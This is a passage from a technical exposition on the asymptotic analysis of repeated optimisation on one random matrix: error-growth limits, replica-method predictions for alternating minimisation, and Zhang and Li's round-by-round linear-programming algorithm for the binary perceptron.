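The growth of the error with T is harder to avoid, even for first-order updates. Consider an algorithm that multiplies its current vector alternately by G and Gᵀ, scaled so that the squared length grows roughly like Cᵀ over T steps, for a constant C > 1. The actual squared length differs from its prediction by about Cᵀ/√n, where n is the number of samples. For C = 2, this difference reaches 1 after about 10 steps when n = 10⁶ and after about 20 steps when n = 10¹². Therefore, no theorem that covers all first-order updates can guarantee small absolute errors for more than a constant multiple of log n steps.

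Celentano and colleagues' bound falls slightly short of this limit. If C does not grow with T, the bound covers somewhat fewer than log n/log log n first-order steps because of its (T!)² factor.

The example is a worst case, because the algorithm amplifies every error. An algorithm that contracts, such as the proximal point method on a strongly convex loss, damps its early errors, and a more specialised argument might cover many more of its steps. But in non-convex problems, small differences often do grow at first. Phase retrieval from a random start, for example, needs on the order of log p steps to come close to the solution, which is about the most a general theorem can cover.

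The 2025 paper derives no convergence rates for particular algorithms. Celentano and colleagues announced a companion paper that would derive them for some concrete methods and give a canonical, infinite-dimensional description of the state evolution. The companion paper does not appear to have come out as of late 2026.

### Predictions from the replica method

Physicists have used the replica method to analyse multi-stage training with fewer restrictions. In *Asymptotic Dynamics of Alternating Minimization for Bilinear Regression* (2024), Okajima and Takahashi track an algorithm that solves a sequence of regressions on the same data.

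The method replaces each fit with a probability distribution concentrated near its minimiser. The distribution at each stage has a normalising constant Z that depends on G, so an average over G involves the factor 1/Z for every stage. The replica method writes 1/Z as Z^(m−1) with m = 0, but does the calculation for positive integers m, where the power simply means m − 1 extra copies of the same fit. If a and b run over all copies and stages, the average over G is

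E exp( i Σ_a u_aᵀGw_a ) = exp( −½ Σ_{a,b} (u_a·u_b)(w_a·w_b) ).

Only overlaps remain, including those between different stages, and no conditioning is needed. The last step sets m to zero in a formula derived for positive integers. Neither this step nor the usual assumption that all copies are interchangeable has a general justification. For single convex fits, however, such predictions have repeatedly proved correct.

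A bilinear model predicts each outcome as a product of two linear scores, (aᵢᵀw)(bᵢᵀv), where aᵢ and bᵢ are two sets of features. Fitting w and v together is a non-convex problem, but if we hold v fixed, fitting w is an ordinary regression. Alternating minimisation switches between the two. With sᵢ = bᵢᵀv, the fit for w has the min-max form above, with

L(u) = Σᵢ ( uᵢyᵢ/sᵢ + uᵢ²/(2sᵢ²) ).

The curvature in uᵢ is 1/sᵢ², which is very large when sᵢ is near zero and very small when sᵢ is large. The smoothness condition of the rigorous theorem therefore fails, but the replica calculation does not need that condition.

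Okajima and Takahashi also conclude that the algorithm cannot recover the true parameters from a random start. If v starts with no overlap with its true value v₀, the average of yᵢsᵢaᵢ is zero, because it is proportional to v·v₀. Neither the first regression for w nor any later regression then recovers any signal. A real random start has an overlap of about 1/√p, which vanishes in the limit. The prediction therefore holds for any fixed number of steps, but it does not determine what happens after about log p steps. They also compare their predictions, including those for the correlations between iterates at different times, with finite-size experiments.

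*The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) studies self-training, or retraining on pseudo-labels, for data from a Gaussian mixture. The rigorous theorem does not cover this setting as stated, because it assumes data without class means. Labels of ±1 also break the Lipschitz dependence on earlier steps, as the signs in phase retrieval do. Soft labels avoid this second problem because they vary smoothly with the score, so self-training with soft labels and a strongly convex loss is closer to the cases that Celentano and colleagues' proof covers.

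## What happens when linear programs are solved repeatedly on one random matrix?

A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Its objective has no curvature and its constraints are hard, so the guarantee for repeated fits with smooth, strongly convex penalties does not cover it. In November 2026, Jianan Zhang and Shuangping Li used a different method to analyse repeated linear programs on one matrix in *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron*.

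With its weights rescaled to +1 and −1, the binary perceptron from the discussion of storage capacity asks for a vector w such that

(Gw)ᵢ ≥ κ√p for every row i.

There are p unknown signs and n inequalities, so the density is n/p, the inverse of γ. Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can find solutions at every density up to the zero-margin capacity of about 0.833.

### Isolated solutions

*Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* proves that, at every positive density, almost every solution of the binary perceptron differs from every other solution in at least a fixed fraction of its signs. The exceptions make up at most a fraction exp(−c√p) of all solutions, for some constant c > 0. In other random constraint problems, such as colouring a random graph, this kind of shattering begins only at high density, around where known fast algorithms tend to fail. In the binary perceptron, fast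 algorithms do find solutions at low density, even though the shattering is already present there.

These algorithms do not seem to reach typical solutions. According to *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026), an algorithm whose output changes little under small changes to the data cannot reliably find an isolated solution. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) gives a similar result for online algorithms, which fix each sign before seeing the later columns of G. So an algorithm of either kind that succeeds reliably must find the rare solutions that have close neighbours.

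*The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026) determines the density threshold for online algorithms. At zero margin, a computer-assisted proof places it between 0.32747 and 0.36664. An explicit algorithm succeeds below the threshold with a number of arithmetic operations proportional to np, while no online algorithm succeeds with high probability above it, however much computation it uses.

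Neither restriction applies to a linear program. It uses the whole matrix before any sign is fixed, so it is not online. Its solution is a corner of a polytope, and a small change in G can move the solution to a distant corner, so it is not stable.

### Freezing signs round by round

The algorithm of Zhang and Li lets each entry of w take any value between −1 and 1. In round t it draws a new random Gaussian direction v_t and solves

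maximise v_tᵀw subject to −1 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 and (Gw)ᵢ ≥ κ_t√p.

It then freezes every entry that has reached +1 or −1 and starts the next round with the remaining entries. The margins κ₁ > κ₂ > … decrease from round to round because otherwise the inequalities that stopped one round would also obstruct the next.

A toy example has three unknowns and two inequalities, with the factor √p left out:

w₁ − 2w₂ + w₃ ≥ κ and w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃ ≥ κ.

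| Round | Margin | Direction for the free entries | Solution | Tight inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | both |
| 2 | 0.4 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1, −0.2) | the second |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1 | (1, −1, −1) | none |

With the final signs, both left-hand sides equal 2. If the last direction had been positive, w₃ would have moved only to −0.05, and the algorithm would have needed another round. After every round, the number of free entries equals the number of tight inequalities, as it does at any corner where no more constraints meet than are needed to define it. The proof uses this fact.

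### The first round

Only the first round sees a fresh matrix, so the CGMT applies to it directly. With a multiplier uᵢ ≥ 0 for each inequality, the linear program becomes

max over w, min over u ≥ 0 of { v₁ᵀw + uᵀGw/√p − κ₁Σᵢuᵢ }.

In the auxiliary problem, write ρ√p for the length of w and b√p for the length of u. Optimising over the directions of both vectors leaves, per unknown,

√(1 + b²)·φ(ρ) − b·d(ρ), with d(ρ)² = (n/p)·E[(κ₁ − ρZ)₊²].

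Here Z is a standard Gaussian variable and φ(ρ) is the largest E[ZY] over random variables Y between −1 and 1 with E[Y²] = ρ². Minimising over b gives √(φ² − d²) when φ is at least d. Otherwise the expression falls without limit as b grows, because no w of that length satisfies the inequalities. The program's value is the maximum of √(φ² − d²) over all ρ.

At a density of 0.60 rows per unknown and κ₁ = 0.589, the best ρ is 0.83. A typical entry of w behaves like Z/0.608 clipped to [−1, 1], so it freezes when |Z| > 0.608, which happens for 54.3% of entries. The margin of a typical row behaves like max(κ₁, ρZ), so 76.1% of the rows are tight. This gives 0.60 × 0.761 = 0.457 tight rows per unknown, which equals the share of free entries.

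The localisation argument needs the objective to worsen as a vector moves away from the predicted solution. The linear program has no penalty to provide this curvature, so it comes from the random matrix. A longer w makes the margins Gw more variable, which acts on w like a ridge penalty of strength τ = 0.608. If a vector has the right length but its entries differ from the predicted ones by 0.1 in root mean square, the objective worsens by at least τ·0.1²/2 ≈ 0.003 per unknown.

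### Why one round was the limit

Li, Schramm and Zhou had analysed the first round in *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron*, then switched to random-walk steps because "our sharp probabilistic tools no longer apply" once the first solution is known. The random walk requires little of the matrix except that its rows have roughly their usual lengths. Their guarantee still reached a density of 0.1, far above the 0.005 of an earlier algorithm by Kim and Roche.

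Even if the direction v₂ is new, the matrix is no longer fresh after the first program, because G determined which entries froze and which rows became tight. In the toy example, the first solution constrains all three columns of G. That solution was (1, 0, 0), so Gw₁ is the first column of G, and both its entries must equal 1. The second and third entries of w₁ stayed free, and both multipliers were 1. At a free entry the objective and the multipliers balance, so the second and third columns each sum to −1.

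### Comparing the true matrix with a Gaussian one

All these facts are linear equations in the entries of G. Zhang and Li record the full history of each round, namely the solution w_r, its margins Gw_r, the multipliers u_r, the vector Gᵀu_r, the tight rows and the free entries. They then compare two distributions for G:

- the true distribution, given that the algorithm produced this history,
- the Gaussian distribution, given only the linear equations that fix Gw_r and Gᵀu_r in each round.

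Gaussian conditioning gives an explicit formula for the second. The two differ because the true distribution also takes into account that w_r and u_r came out as solutions. For each round r, let C_r be the square block of G with the tight rows and the free columns. The true density divided by the Gaussian density is proportional to

(det C₁)² · (det C₂)² · … , with one factor for each past round.

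The same effect appeared earlier in the equation ax = b, where conditioning on the solution multiplied the density by |a|. Each round has two such equations. The tight rows determine the free entries of w_r through C_r, and the objective determines the multipliers through its transpose, so the density is multiplied by the squared determinant of C_r. In the toy example, C₁ has rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2), and this factor is 9.

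The inequalities add no further factors to the density. Given the recorded margins, the slack rows are slack for every matrix that satisfies the equations. The frozen entries must also press against their bounds, but the probability of this depends only on the history, so it cancels when the density is normalised.

Weighting by a squared determinant sounds drastic, but it changes a large Gaussian matrix very little. Let C be an m × m matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries. Then

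E[(det C)⁴] / (E[(det C)²])² = (m + 1)(m + 2)/2,

and the logarithm of this ratio bounds the relative entropy between the weighted and the unweighted distribution. For m = 500 the bound is 11.7, although the matrix has 250,000 random entries.

By Talagrand's transport inequality, one can draw a matrix from each distribution jointly so that the average squared difference, summed over all entries, is at most twice the relative entropy. In the example this bound is 23.5, while the total squared size of a matrix is about 250,000, so the root-mean-square distance between the two matrices is at most about 1% of their length.

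The block C_r in the algorithm does not have exactly this form, because the history already fixes some combinations of its entries. Zhang and Li expand the determinant into smaller Gaussian determinants and show that, after any fixed number of rounds, the relative entropy is still of order log p on average over histories. The difference between the two matrices then changes uᵀGw/√p by at most a multiple of √(p log p), for vectors u and w of length about √p. The value of the linear program and the gap used in the localisation argument are both of order p, so the conclusions for the Gaussian matrix carry over to the true one.

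### Later rounds

As with smooth penalties, the CGMT now applies to the part of the Gaussian matrix that the history leaves random. In round t, the auxiliary problem depends on 2t − 1 order parameters:

- the mean square of the new entries,
- the overlaps of the step w_t − w_{t−1} with the t − 1 earlier solutions,
- the overlaps of the same step with the t − 1 earlier vectors Gᵀu_r.

The first round has a single order parameter, ρ², and the third has five. The limiting value is again the maximum of √(φ² − d²), where φ is now the largest correlation with a fresh Gaussian vector that a step with these overlaps can achieve, and d is the smallest correction that brings all the predicted margins up to κ_t. A free entry again becomes a Gaussian number cut off at ±1, but the Gaussian is now shifted by a combination of the entry's earlier values. A row margin becomes a shifted Gaussian number cut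 off from below at κ_t.

These distributions do not by themselves determine how many entries freeze, because an entry of 0.9999 and an entry of 1 look almost the same. In the first round at density 0.60, the predicted distributions imply that at most 54.3% of the entries can equal ±1 in the limit, and that there are at most 0.457 tight rows per unknown. A corner needs at least one tight constraint per unknown, counting both tight rows and entries at ±1. The two upper bounds add up to exactly one, so both must be attained.

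### What the theorem covers

For a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, Zhang and Li prove that the recursion gives the limiting share of frozen entries in every round, and the joint distributions of the entries and of the margins over all rounds. Their result requires that the number of rounds stay fixed as n and p grow, that the margins strictly decrease, and that the first program be feasible with some slack.

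The same limits hold when the entries are independent with mean zero, variance one and tails no heavier than Gaussian ones, such as random signs. The proof swaps entries, as for a single fit, but first replaces each linear program with a smooth quadratic one, whose solution changes continuously with the entries. The entries must still be independent, because the change of variables that removes correlations between features in regression would distort the cube of allowed vectors here.

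The complete algorithm runs a fixed number of rounds and then rounds the entries that are still free with the random-walk method of Li, Schramm and Zhou. Rounding lowers every margin by a known amount, of order √(q log(1/q)) when a fraction q of the entries is free. If the margin after the last round exceeds the target by more than this amount, the algorithm finds a solution in polynomial time with high probability.

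Many rounds are necessary because rounding too early lowers the margins too much. With the constants in the proof, rounding after the first round at density 0.60 would lower them by about 10.8, but only 0.589 is available. Once only one entry in a million is free, rounding lowers them by less than 0.03.

### How far the algorithm gets

Zhang and Li evaluated the recursion at density 0.60 and zero target margin, lowering κ_t gradually from 0.589. They approximated the distributions with thousands of sample points and repeated the calculation with three random seeds. Every run met the condition at round 119, where the margin was 0.035 and about one entry in a million was free. After rounding, the margin was between 0.007 and 0.010.

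This is numerical evidence, not a proof, that the algorithm succeeds at density 0.60. The theorem shows that the algorithm works if the exact recursion meets the condition, but the computed values have no rigorous error bound. The published evaluation also covers only one density, so it does not show where the algorithm stops working.

| Density n/p | What happens at zero margin | Status |
|---|---|---|
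| 0.1 | One linear program with random-walk rounding succeeds | Proved |
| 0.327 | An online algorithm succeeds | Proved with computer assistance |
| 0.367 | No online algorithm succeeds beyond this density | Proved with computer assistance |
| 0.60 | Repeated linear programs with rounding succeed | Theorem plus a numerical evaluation |
| 0.74 | Message-passing heuristics succeed up to about here | Simulations |
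| 0.833 | Solutions stop existing | Proved with computer assistance |

Three runs on actual matrices with 1,024 unknowns and 614 inequalities were encouraging. In one, the first program had no solution, which can easily happen at this size because κ₁ was within 0.2% of the largest feasible margin. The other two had frozen an average of 55.1%, 62.6% and 66.4% of the entries after rounds one, two and three, compared with predictions of 54.3%, 60.1% and 63.8%. All entries had frozen by round 120 in one run and round 109 in the other, so neither needed the rounding stage. Taking the signs of the current w already solved the problem at rounds 44 and 40, respectively.

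The proof gives no useful guarantee at this size because its bound on the relative entropy can double with every round, and by round 119 the factor exceeds 10³⁵. The bound would be informative only for even larger p, although the two successful runs suggest that the recursion is accurate for much smaller matrices than the bound requires.
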